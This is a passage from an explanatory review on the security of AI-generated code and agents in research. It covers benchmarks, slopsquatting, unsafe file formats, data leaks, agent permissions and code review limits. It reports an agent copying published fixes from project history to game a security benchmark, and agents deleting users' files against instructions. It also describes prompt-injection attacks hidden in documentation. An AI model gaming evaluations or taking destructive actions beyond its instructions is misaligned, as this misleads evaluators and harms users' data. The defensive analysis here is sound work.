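It is also unclear which judge is closer to a human expert on integrity. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with the scientists' own criticisms, and the two agreed in all 41 cases on whether a paper had met its research goal. But the researchers asked the scientists about the papers' goals, weaknesses and quality, not whether the numbers matched the files.

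A judge may also check too little of a paper. GPT-6 Astra rated Opus 5.5's papers highly for integrity, but the provenance checker certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers. Only two or three items on the judge's checklist for each paper covered whether numbers were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may report its headline results correctly while many of its other numbers have no clear source, though they have not tested this on a larger sample.

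Judges also agree more closely with human experts when they can open the files and run code. Fei and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge with that access scored 0.75, while one that read only the transcript of the run scored 0.53.

The same model can give very different verdicts under different auditing procedures. Shen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in three auditing systems to decide which of the 96 repositories had code that contradicted the report. Their own system classified 78% of the repositories correctly, and Codex 42%. The third system, adapted from the method of Luo and colleagues, found all 28 faulty repositories but also flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones.

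## How often does generated code contain security vulnerabilities?

In September 2026, the best agent on a leading security benchmark wrote working code for 87% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 37%. In the study that introduced the benchmark, which used models from 2025, no agent did both for more than 13% of the tasks. Every task comes from code where programmers once left a vulnerability, so these figures don't describe generated code in general. They also depend on how the testers look for vulnerabilities, because every method misses some.

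### How researchers find vulnerabilities

Many studies classify vulnerabilities with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that groups security weaknesses into numbered types. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as part of a database command.

A static scanner looks for dangerous patterns in a program without running it. It can check thousands of programs with little effort, but it finds only the weaknesses that its rules cover. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) found in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* that CodeQL, the scanner most earlier studies relied on, can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. For example, CodeQL did not flag a program that ran a user-supplied script without checking it for malicious commands.

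The scanner CodeQL rated 98.8% of one set of programs by Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model, as secure, while two other scanners, Bandit and Bearer, rated 74.8% and 65.4% of them as secure. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, because scanners also flag harmless code. The researchers therefore read a separate sample of 44 programs themselves and found that each scanner had missed vulnerabilities in between 12 and 19 of them. Two language models used as detectors had a false alarm rate of nearly 50%. One flagged a program because it might leak secrets into its log, but the program kept no log.

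An exploit test attacks the program. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

In a manual attack, a security expert studies the program and tries to break into it. The expert can find flaws that no rule or prepared exploit covers, such as being able to see another customer's order by changing a number in a web address. But this is slow, and the expert may still miss flaws. Even ordinary review is expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, assumes that reviewing a patch takes half an hour at $100 an hour. Reviewing one agent's 156 working patches would then cost $7,800, over ten times the $672 spent running the agent. None of these methods can show that a program has no vulnerabilities, although machine-checked proofs can rule out specific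 kinds.

A security score also means little unless the code works, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making models write safer code and found that they often removed the risky lines instead of fixing them. In one case, a model had written a working program that created files in a folder without checking the folder's name. With one of the methods applied, the model wrote little more than the opening lines, which would pass every security check.

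### SusVibes: rebuilding features that people once got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, the benchmark behind the figures of 87% and 37%. The version they presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects and covers 79 CWE types. Each task takes five steps to build and score:

1. Find a past change that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
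2. Go back to the version just before the fix, which works but is vulnerable.
3. Delete the vulnerable feature, and write a request that describes what the feature should do without mentioning the vulnerability.
4. Ask a coding agent to build the feature.
5. Run the project's ordinary tests on the result, then the security tests from step 1. Count the code as working if it passes the ordinary tests, and as secure only if it passes both sets.

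The researchers kept a task only if the old, vulnerable version passed the ordinary tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. They also read all the security tests and rewrote those that depended on incidental details of the human fix.

The study tested 12 combinations of model and agent software. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest rate of any combination. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all 12 combinations, the share of tasks with working and secure code ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

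One task was to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. When an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned immediately. The secure version runs a dummy check in that case, so that failed logins all take about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. The function still accepted correct passwords and rejected incorrect ones, so it passed the ordinary tests.

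All the agents had received a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks the likely CWE types from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the CWE type to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even telling the agent the exact type of weakness produced only about six more secure solutions out of 186, and much of that gain could be due to chance. When the agent had to pick the types itself, it chose about seven per task, though usually only one was right, and it still missed many of the right ones. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been secure stopped working, possibly because the agent focused on security and neglected the feature's requirements.

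### The newest SusVibes scores

Endor Labs, a software security company, runs a public leaderboard based on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. In *Agent Security League* (2026), Compagna explains that 21 of those tasks had security tests that an agent could hardly pass without knowing the original fix. One test required an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent's code blocked the attack but failed the test because its error message was worded differently. The leaderboard scores agents only on the other 179 tasks.

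| Source | Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, ICML 2026 | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
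| Haynes, September 2026 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Haynes, September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The April row comes from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In June, the benchmark listed 21 combinations, none with a secure rate above 24%. Of the 156 working solutions Fable 5.1 had written by September, 67 also passed the security tests, and the other 89 (57%) still had the old vulnerability.

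About 42% of the working code from the two newest models in the table was secure. Haynes describes this as a step change from about 30% before, but Opus 5 had already reached 44%. Fable 5.1 overtook Opus 5 by producing more working code, though its working code was no more likely to be secure.

Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. Compagna estimates that scores are uncertain by two or three percentage points, because an agent's results can vary when it repeats the same task. Endor Labs also reports two different secure rates for Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one task.

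The choice of agent software can matter more. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a secure rate of 29% for Fable 5 in Cursor, compared with 19.6% in Claude Code. Timeouts and remembered fixes lowered the Claude Code score, so the gap is not purely a difference in security.

Agents can also score well by finding the published fix. In early 2026, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to write secure code for 64% of the tasks. But Endor Labs concluded that the agent had taken 163 of its 200 solutions from the project's stored history, and its secure rate was 1.5% without them. Endor Labs has since blocked access to the history and told agents not to search for fixes.

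A model may still reproduce a fix memorized from its training data, which is harder to prevent. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes patches that reproduced comments from the original fix, some of them hundreds of characters long. The leaderboard counts such solutions as failures. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), counting them as successes would raise Fable 5.1's secure rate from 37.4% to 41.3% and Opus 5's from 32.4% to 46.4%. Although a memorized fix protects a user as well as any other, the lower figures are the better guide to new code, because a new program has no published fix to reproduce.

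### SecureVibeBench and the comparison with people

The vulnerability in a SusVibes task may have entered the project years before the version the agent receives. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts agents in the situation where a programmer first introduced the vulnerability. Its 105 tasks come from 41 projects in C and C++. Programs in these languages can accidentally read or write outside the memory meant for their data, and attackers can use such errors to crash a program, take control of it or steal data.

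The difficult part was finding the change that had introduced each vulnerability. The researchers began with 4,993 known vulnerabilities and analyzed the projects' histories, which gave them a change that may have introduced the vulnerability in 1,632 cases. They then ran an exploit on the versions before and after each change, and kept the 254 cases in which it failed before the change and succeeded after it. They dropped cases that lacked usable tests or were too complex, which left 105.

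The agent receives the project as it was just before the vulnerable change, along with a request for the same feature. The researchers sort its code into four groups:

- **Incorrect:** it behaves differently from the human version on the project's tests.
- **Correct but vulnerable:** the original exploit still works.
- **Correct but suspicious:** the exploit fails, but a static scanner called Semgrep finds a possible new weakness.
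- **Correct and secure:** it passes all three checks.

The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. The other 76.2% includes code that didn't work and code that may have been flagged by mistake, so it isn't a vulnerability rate. The model dates from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

This design biases the comparison with people in the agents' favor. A human programmer introduced a vulnerability in each of the 105 tasks, so the human score is zero by design. The best agent avoided the human mistake and wrote working code in 25 of them. We can't conclude that agents write more secure code than people do, because the benchmark leaves out features that people built securely. A fair test would also include those features and measure how often agents introduce vulnerabilities in them.

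### What Veracode's 55% measures

Veracode, which sells code scanning tools, reports a much higher rate of vulnerabilities. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) tested more than 150 models and found that about 55% of the generated code was secure. But the 80 tasks are narrow. In each one, the model completes a single function from a comment describing what it should do. The tasks cover four languages and four types of weakness, with five tasks for each combination. Veracode's own scanner checks whether the result is secure.

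The result depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode chose to test. Models avoided SQL injection in 82% of the relevant tasks and weak encryption in 86%. But they avoided cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code inserted by an attacker, in only 15%, and log injection, in which an attacker adds false entries to a program's log, in only 13%. Some of the reported flaws may also be false alarms, because a scanner that sees one function can't tell whether another part of the program would have cleaned the input first.

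With equal numbers of tasks for each weakness and each language, the rates by weakness and the rates by language should both average 55%. They average 49% and 51.5% respectively, so Veracode must have calculated them from different sets of models or results.

Veracode argues that security has barely improved in two years, although in its own results OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reached 70–72%. The newest models it names are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, so its flat trend doesn't cover the later models that improved so much on SusVibes. Veracode also claims that models have become excellent at writing code that works, but it measured only whether the code had valid syntax, which is a much weaker standard.

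### What happens when people use an AI assistant

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete programs where a security mistake was possible, and about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%.

These studies tested the tool's suggestions without a person deciding which to accept. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is dangerous because people who are confident in their code have less reason to check it for flaws.

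Another experiment suggests that the assistant's effect on security may be smaller. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that Sandoval and colleagues found that people writing C with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on tasks both with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it. This result can't show whether Copilot made their code more or less secure, but it does show that code professionals write without an assistant can't be assumed to be secure.

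The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, but only a few raised it with Copilot, and many still did not realise that their finished code was insecure. Asking Copilot specifically about security sometimes led to better code, but Copilot did not reliably find every kind of mistake.

### Why working code can be insecure

Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, but they seldom cover what an attacker would try. Haynes gives an example from Vyper, a programming language whose compiler once recorded the new length of a list before copying in the data. A safety check could then pass when it should have failed, and the program could write outside the list. The fix was to copy the data first. If someone undid this change, all of the project's functional tests would still pass.

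People also leave security requirements out of their requests. Someone who asks for a page that displays an error log may not say who should be allowed to read it. Home Assistant, which controls devices in the home, once displayed such a log at an address that required no login, so anyone on the network could read it. When Fable 5.1 rebuilt this feature for SusVibes, it read the surrounding code, found that this kind of address skipped the login check, and used one that required a login. No other agent on the leaderboard had solved the task securely.

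Veracode offers two further explanations, but its own figures and the newer SusVibes results give reasons to doubt both. One is that models copy bad habits from old public code, which could explain why only 29% of their Java code passed, compared with 62% of their Python. Veracode's main example is the old practice of building database commands by joining pieces of text, which allows SQL injection. But models usually avoid SQL injection, so old code can't be the whole explanation, though it may still matter for Java.

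Veracode also argues that preventing weaknesses such as cross-site scripting requires following data through many lines and files, which current models can't do. Fable 5.1 solved the Home Assistant task, which depended on understanding how several files worked together, so this limit may not be fixed. A simpler explanation for the vulnerabilities is that training rewards code for passing functional tests, since the secure and insecure versions of Vyper's compiler would earn the same reward.

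### Do these benchmarks overstate everyday risk?

These benchmark results almost certainly overstate how often an ordinary piece of generated code is vulnerable. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench contain only features where a programmer had already made a mistake, while a typical function that averages a column of numbers offers an attacker little to exploit. Dai and colleagues point out that nearly 100% of generated code counts as secure on simple programming exercises, which offer few chances to make a security mistake.

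SusVibes understates the risk in another respect. Its security tests come from the fix for one known vulnerability, so a solution can pass them and still contain a different one. SecureVibeBench also scans for new weaknesses, but a scanner will miss some.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined complete, real applications that people had made by vibe coding, and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of those that were publicly available online. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were rated critical or high in severity, and many were access control flaws, such as those that let users see or do things they shouldn't.

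Most applications can contain a vulnerability even when few of their features do. If an application has 50 features and each independently has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The same calculation applies to large applications written by people, so the 91.0% doesn't show that people would have done better than agents.

Nearly every preventive measure the study tested reduced vulnerabilities to some extent, a more encouraging result than SusVibes found. The most effective measures were asking for code fit for public release and using agent software with added security protections.

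Counting the published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code would avoid the artificial tasks, but tracing them is difficult. Researchers must first find the change that introduced each vulnerability, and Chen, Huang and colleagues could confirm it for only 254 of the 4,993 they started with. Researchers must then work out whether an AI tool wrote that change, and many programmers leave no record of using one. People have also had less time to find faults in newer code. Any such count is therefore likely to be too low and, as with ordinary bugs, calculating a rate from it would require knowing AI's share of all code.

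## Which security flaws matter in code written for research?

A script that runs only on a researcher's laptop can still give an attacker access, even if nobody connects to the laptop. If the script installs a malicious package or opens a malicious file, the attacker's code runs with the researcher's permissions.

Which security flaws matter in research code depends on where the code runs and what data it handles. Many hardly matter in a script that only its author uses. SQL injection, for example, requires someone other than the author to type text into the program.

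| Situation | Flaws that matter most |
|---|---|
| Private script on harmless data | Malicious packages and files, and agents that delete the wrong folder |
| Script on confidential data | The same flaws, plus passwords or personal data that end up in logs, public code or a model provider's records |
| Code on a shared cluster | All of these, plus files that other users can read or change, and damage to other groups' work |
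| Public website or released package | Missing login checks, injection and other flaws that strangers can exploit |

A released package also passes its flaws on to everyone who installs it, and its author can't know what data they will use it on.

### Invented package names

Python users download most packages from PyPI, a public registry, and JavaScript users from a similar one called npm. Models sometimes name a package that neither registry contains. Usually the installation just fails, which is a nuisance for anyone trying to run the code. But an attacker can register the missing name, a trick known as slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how it works:

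1. The attacker asks models for code and notes which packages they invent.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and the registries don't review first uploads.
3. A researcher asks a model for a script, and the script imports the invented package.
4. The script stops because the package is missing, so the researcher or a coding agent installs it.
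5. The registry supplies the attacker's package, and its code runs on the researcher's machine.

The standard measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist comes from Spracklen and colleagues (2025). They gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and others written by a language model. The models produced 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, which contained over a million package recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

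Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. The rate of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, so commercial models had improved little. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the others (4.8%). Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, inventing at least one package in 3.9% to 5.9% of Python answers. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, and an agent that can look packages up might make fewer mistakes. But the models may have seen these questions in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

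Few of the package names that models invent are later used to distribute malware. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of these had contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The malware record doesn't show whether anyone installed the package. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed because they contained malware.

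Small models, which some researchers run on their own computers, are much less reliable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Adding retrieved information to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%.

Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have published it. A genuine package can also be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four package names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented names, and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the PDF tool is called "tabula-py". It is safer to copy the installation command from the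 library's own documentation and check who publishes the package.

An invented package name can also spread without an attacker's help. "react-codeshift", a blend of two real package names, first appeared in a batch of 47 sets of agent instructions that a language model wrote. Real agents were already trying to run the package when Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026.

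### Data files that run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects such as tables and trained models. As *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains, a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. Whoever made the file can include other instructions, such as one to copy the user's documents. Opening a stranger's pickle file is therefore as risky as running a stranger's program.

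The same line of code can be harmless in one project and dangerous in another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examines the security of published research code, compares two programs that save the result of a slow calculation as a pickle file and load it on the next run. Someone other than the programmer can influence the file in only one of them. A scanner that flags every use of pickle will raise many warnings that a researcher working alone can ignore until the project starts loading files from a shared folder or a website.

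*PickleBall* (2025) cites a report by the security company JFrog on real attacks against data scientists through Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine learning models. The malicious models contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's computer. Formats that store only data, such as CSV for tables and safetensors for models, avoid this problem.

R users have faced a similar risk. Versions before 4.4.0 could run code hidden in an RDS file, R's usual format for saved objects, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-27322* (2024). Updating R removes that particular flaw.

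A program can also run ordinary text as code. Suppose a column in a spreadsheet contains lists written as text, such as "[4, 7, 5]". Either of these lines would turn them into real lists:

```
scores = eval(row["scores"])
scores = ast.literal_eval(row["scores"])
```

The first line runs whatever the cell contains, including a command to delete files. The second line accepts only plain values such as numbers, text and lists. Both give the same result on harmless data, so an ordinary test won't distinguish them. There is little evidence that researchers have been attacked this way, but using the safer line takes no extra effort.

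### Passwords, keys and personal data

Many online services give each user a key, a long password that a program sends with its requests. The simplest way to supply the key is to type it into the code, but then anyone who receives the file can read it. Notebooks store code and its output in one file, so a printed key or patient record stays there after the program finishes. Deleting it from the latest version doesn't remove it from older versions kept by version control.

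*Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US atmospheric research centre NSF NCAR, advises keeping keys in environment variables (settings stored outside the code) or a dedicated secrets store as a precaution. It cites no leaked keys, so it isn't evidence of how common leaks are in research. Anyone who has published a key should cancel it as well as delete it.

Leaks of personal data published with code are better documented. UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers and removes names and addresses before giving researchers the data. Its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026), describes researchers who posted their analysis code on GitHub, as journals often require, and accidentally included participants' data. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally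 published online*. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been unwillingly identified.

The committee blamed careless researchers, and people may have written all of the code. But an agent told to publish a project could make the same mistake by uploading the whole folder, data included. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to check new files with an audit tool before posting them. The committee's more lasting solution is to keep the data on UK Biobank's own platform, so that researchers have none to publish with their code.

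Data can also reach a model provider without the user pasting it into a chat. *AI Coding Agents*, from the University of Southern California's computing centre (USC CARC), explains that an agent sends the provider relevant file contents, command output and error messages. If a program stops at a faulty patient record and prints it, the agent may send that record to the provider. The printed record may also remain in a log that colleagues can read.

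Such a disclosure can break the agreement under which researchers received the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids researchers from entering controlled-access genomic data into public AI tools, and UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* has a similar rule for participants' data. The rules are little evidence of how often researchers break them.

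Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* recommends giving agents synthetic data, which imitate the real data without containing anyone's records. UK Biobank requires researchers to generate such data from published summaries or simulations, because real records with shuffled identity numbers still contain real people's values. Running a model locally also keeps data from the provider, but a small local model is more likely to make up package names.

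### Shared clusters and lab dashboards

On a cluster, many researchers use the same machines and disks. If a program can't open a file, an agent may solve the problem by letting every user read and change it. NSF NCAR tells users to watch for this. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, warns that other people may be able to see the text of commands an agent runs. A password in such a command could therefore be exposed even if every file is private.

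Lab dashboards, web pages that display a group's data or results, can expose data in a similar way. A dashboard that accepts connections only from its own computer is fairly safe on a laptop, but on a shared machine other users may be able to open it unless it requires a login. Opening it to a colleague over the network can also open it to everyone else on that network.

CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, advises users not to let agents start background services or local servers. This advice is also a precaution, not a report of a leak. The closest measurements are from the study of complete vibe-coded applications, where access control flaws were common, but those applications were not lab dashboards.

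### Agents that run commands

Unless restricted, an agent can do anything on a computer that the person who started it can do. In November 2026, Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

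Clear instructions may not prevent this. Cross also describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, even though the user had told it to change only a test copy. Claude Code had misread a directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another. Such reports show that serious losses happen, but not how often.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, a downloaded file or a project's documentation, and the agent treats them as part of its task. For example, a data set's description could include an instruction to upload the user's keys.

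Even documentation that nobody has tampered with can mislead an agent. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers examined files that companies publish for AI agents to read. Some of the files named packages that nobody had registered. The researchers registered one, and in less than an hour a large company's coding agent had contacted their server. This case involved a company rather than a laboratory, but research agents also read documentation and install packages.

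Computing centres disagree about how much freedom to give AI agents. LUMI allows them but recommends running them in a container, a closed-off environment where a program can reach only chosen files. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans autonomous agents from its shared systems and does not count safeguards written only into prompts as human oversight.

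USC CARC's software checks each file or shell command that an agent proposes, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It blocks commands that would destroy another group's data, even if file permissions allow them. However, users can avoid these checks by installing their own copy of Codex.

A researcher can apply the same ideas on a laptop:

| Resource or action | Sensible permission for an agent |
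|---|---|
| Original data | Read only, and no access if the data are confidential and the provider is not approved for them |
| Project folder | Read and write, with backups that the agent cannot reach |
| Other folders, passwords and keys | No access |
| Packages | Use those the researcher has already installed, and ask before adding more |
| Internet | Only the sites that the task needs |
| Deleting files, submitting cluster jobs or publishing code | Ask every time |

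A container can limit which files an agent can access, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending out data inside the container. An agent that reads unfamiliar files or web pages should therefore not have both confidential data and an open internet connection.

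## Why do people miss errors in long generated programs?

People miss errors in long programs mainly because careful reading is slow, and few reviewers have time for it. This was true before language models existed. Generated code adds many more lines to read and probably gives fewer clues about which of them to doubt.

### How the risk grows with length

Suppose that a program has, on average, one error that changes the result in every 5,000 lines, and that errors occur independently. Each line then has a 0.9998 chance of being free of such an error, so for a program of L lines:

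chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.9998ᴸ

This gives about a 4% chance of at least one error in a 200-line script and a 33% chance in a 2,000-line program. A review that finds half of the errors has the same effect as halving the error rate, which still leaves an 18% chance for the longer program.

| Lines | Chance of at least one error | After a review that finds half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% | 2% |
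| 2,000 | 33% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 63% |

To make the 2,000-line program as safe as the unreviewed 200-line script, a reviewer would have to find 90% of its errors.

The rate of one error in 5,000 lines is only an illustration. Soergel's guesses for a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis imply about one in 50,000, which would give the 2,000-line program a 4% chance of containing an error. The table is also based on a reviewer finding the same share of errors in a long program as in a short one, which is probably too optimistic.

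### How fast people can read code

The classic figures on reading speed come from Fagan's (1976) *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which describes an IBM method in which about four people go through a program together. Each first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. They then meet, and one explains every piece of logic aloud while the others look for errors, at about 150 lines an hour. Fagan advised stopping after two hours because most teams became worse at finding errors after that.

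Those speeds are for software such as operating systems. On a business program at the insurer Aetna, the teams prepared at 709 lines an hour and inspected at 539. Each member would need about 29 hours to prepare for and inspect a 2,000-line program at IBM's speeds, and six and a half at Aetna's. Inspections of the Aetna program's design and code found 82% of the errors noticed by the end of six months' use. The true share may be lower, because some errors may never have been noticed.

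Fagan offered these speeds as a planning guide and did not test whether slower teams found more defects. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) later used several hundred inspections to relate effort per thousand lines to effectiveness. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects.

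*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a much larger gap within one organisation. Programmers reviewing their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspecting code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't explain the whole gap, because the colleagues also had the advantage of not having written the code.

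Programmers are often advised to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. The advice goes back to a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. The number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply once a change exceeded 200 lines. Smart Bear, which sells the review software that Cisco used, analysed the data. The study supports short reviews, but it doesn't prove that the share of defects that reviewers find falls at 200 lines, because nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Long changes may have had fewer defects per line, for example because they included more routine code.

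Reviewers also seem to pay less attention to files that come later. The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) re-analysed data on pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that comments fell by about 16% with each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets half as many comments as the first. The drop may be because reviewers don't repeat comments they have already made, so an experiment is better evidence. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people to review two files that each contained a planted defect. The odds of finding one of the defects were 64% lower when its file came last, so if half of the reviewers would find it in the first file, only about 26% would find it in the last. The order made no difference for the other defect.

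Individual readers miss many errors, even in laboratory experiments. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, cites a series of code inspection experiments in which individuals usually found 40% of the defects or fewer. In one of them, individuals found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. Three people who each found a random 23% would together find 54%, so readers probably tend to miss the same errors, though teams may also lose some findings in discussion. In Panko's own spreadsheet experiment, students found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups of three, also less than the 95% expected if their misses were unrelated.

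Panko also found no evidence for the common belief that checking whether a result looks reasonable catches the most serious errors. Many researchers check generated code this way.

### What changes when a model writes the code

A person usually has to understand an unfamiliar program to change it successfully. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a built-in "control gate". A model removes the gate because its user can accept a change that passes the tests while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students greatly overestimated how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He suggests that people may overestimate their understanding of algorithms too.

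Spinellis also argues that faulty generated code is harder to recognise. People make mistakes through overload, a lapse of attention or a misread specification, among other causes, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author may notice them. A model produces probable text, so even its mistakes tend to look right. It can write the wrong formula as fluently as the right one, without the clumsy passages that may show where a colleague was confused. This is plausible, but Spinellis offers no measurements. However, CodeRabbit found more readability problems in AI pull requests than in human ones, so generated code isn't always tidy.

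Comments and labels can mislead a reader too, as the "t-test" label on Morey's z-test did. The Cisco study offers some indirect evidence on explanations. In about 15% of its reviews, the programmer had added notes for the reviewers, who then found hardly any defects. Either the programmers had found their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes had stopped the reviewers from thinking. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, partly because reviewers often argued with the notes. Generated comments deserve less confidence, because a model usually writes them along with the code, so they don't show that anyone went back over it.

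Generated code may also have no author who remembers the reasons for it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about pull requests written by AI. Their term "reviewability debt" covers the missing reasons, checks and accountability that the reviewer has to make up for. A researcher who inherits a generated script may have nobody to ask why it excludes patients under 40. The model will suggest a reason if asked, but it may be a new guess rather than the original reason.

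Models can also make mistakes where a reviewer would not think to look. In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a model refactoring a program, which means reorganising its code without changing what it does. While moving a block of code from one file to another, the model changed "break" to "continue". "Break" ends a loop, while "continue" skips to its next round, so the program kept repeating a step that should have ended with an error message, and the system crashed.

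A programmer would normally move such a block by cutting and pasting, which can't alter a word in the middle. To catch the model's change, a reviewer would have had to compare the old and new blocks word by word. The crash at least revealed the problem. In analysis code, the same substitution could produce a silent error. Suppose a laboratory instrument saves its measurements, then a line reading "END", then some calibration readings:

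```
for row in rows:
    if row[0] == "END":
        break
    values.append(float(row[1]))
```

If the program used "continue" instead of "break", it would skip the "END" line and add the calibration readings to the measurements. Eight measurements averaging 5 and two calibration readings of 10 would give an average of 6, without any error message.

### Short programs and confident reviewers

People also miss many errors in short code, so length isn't the only reason they miss them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to complete six small Python tasks, each requiring a single function. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the checks that participants could run but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

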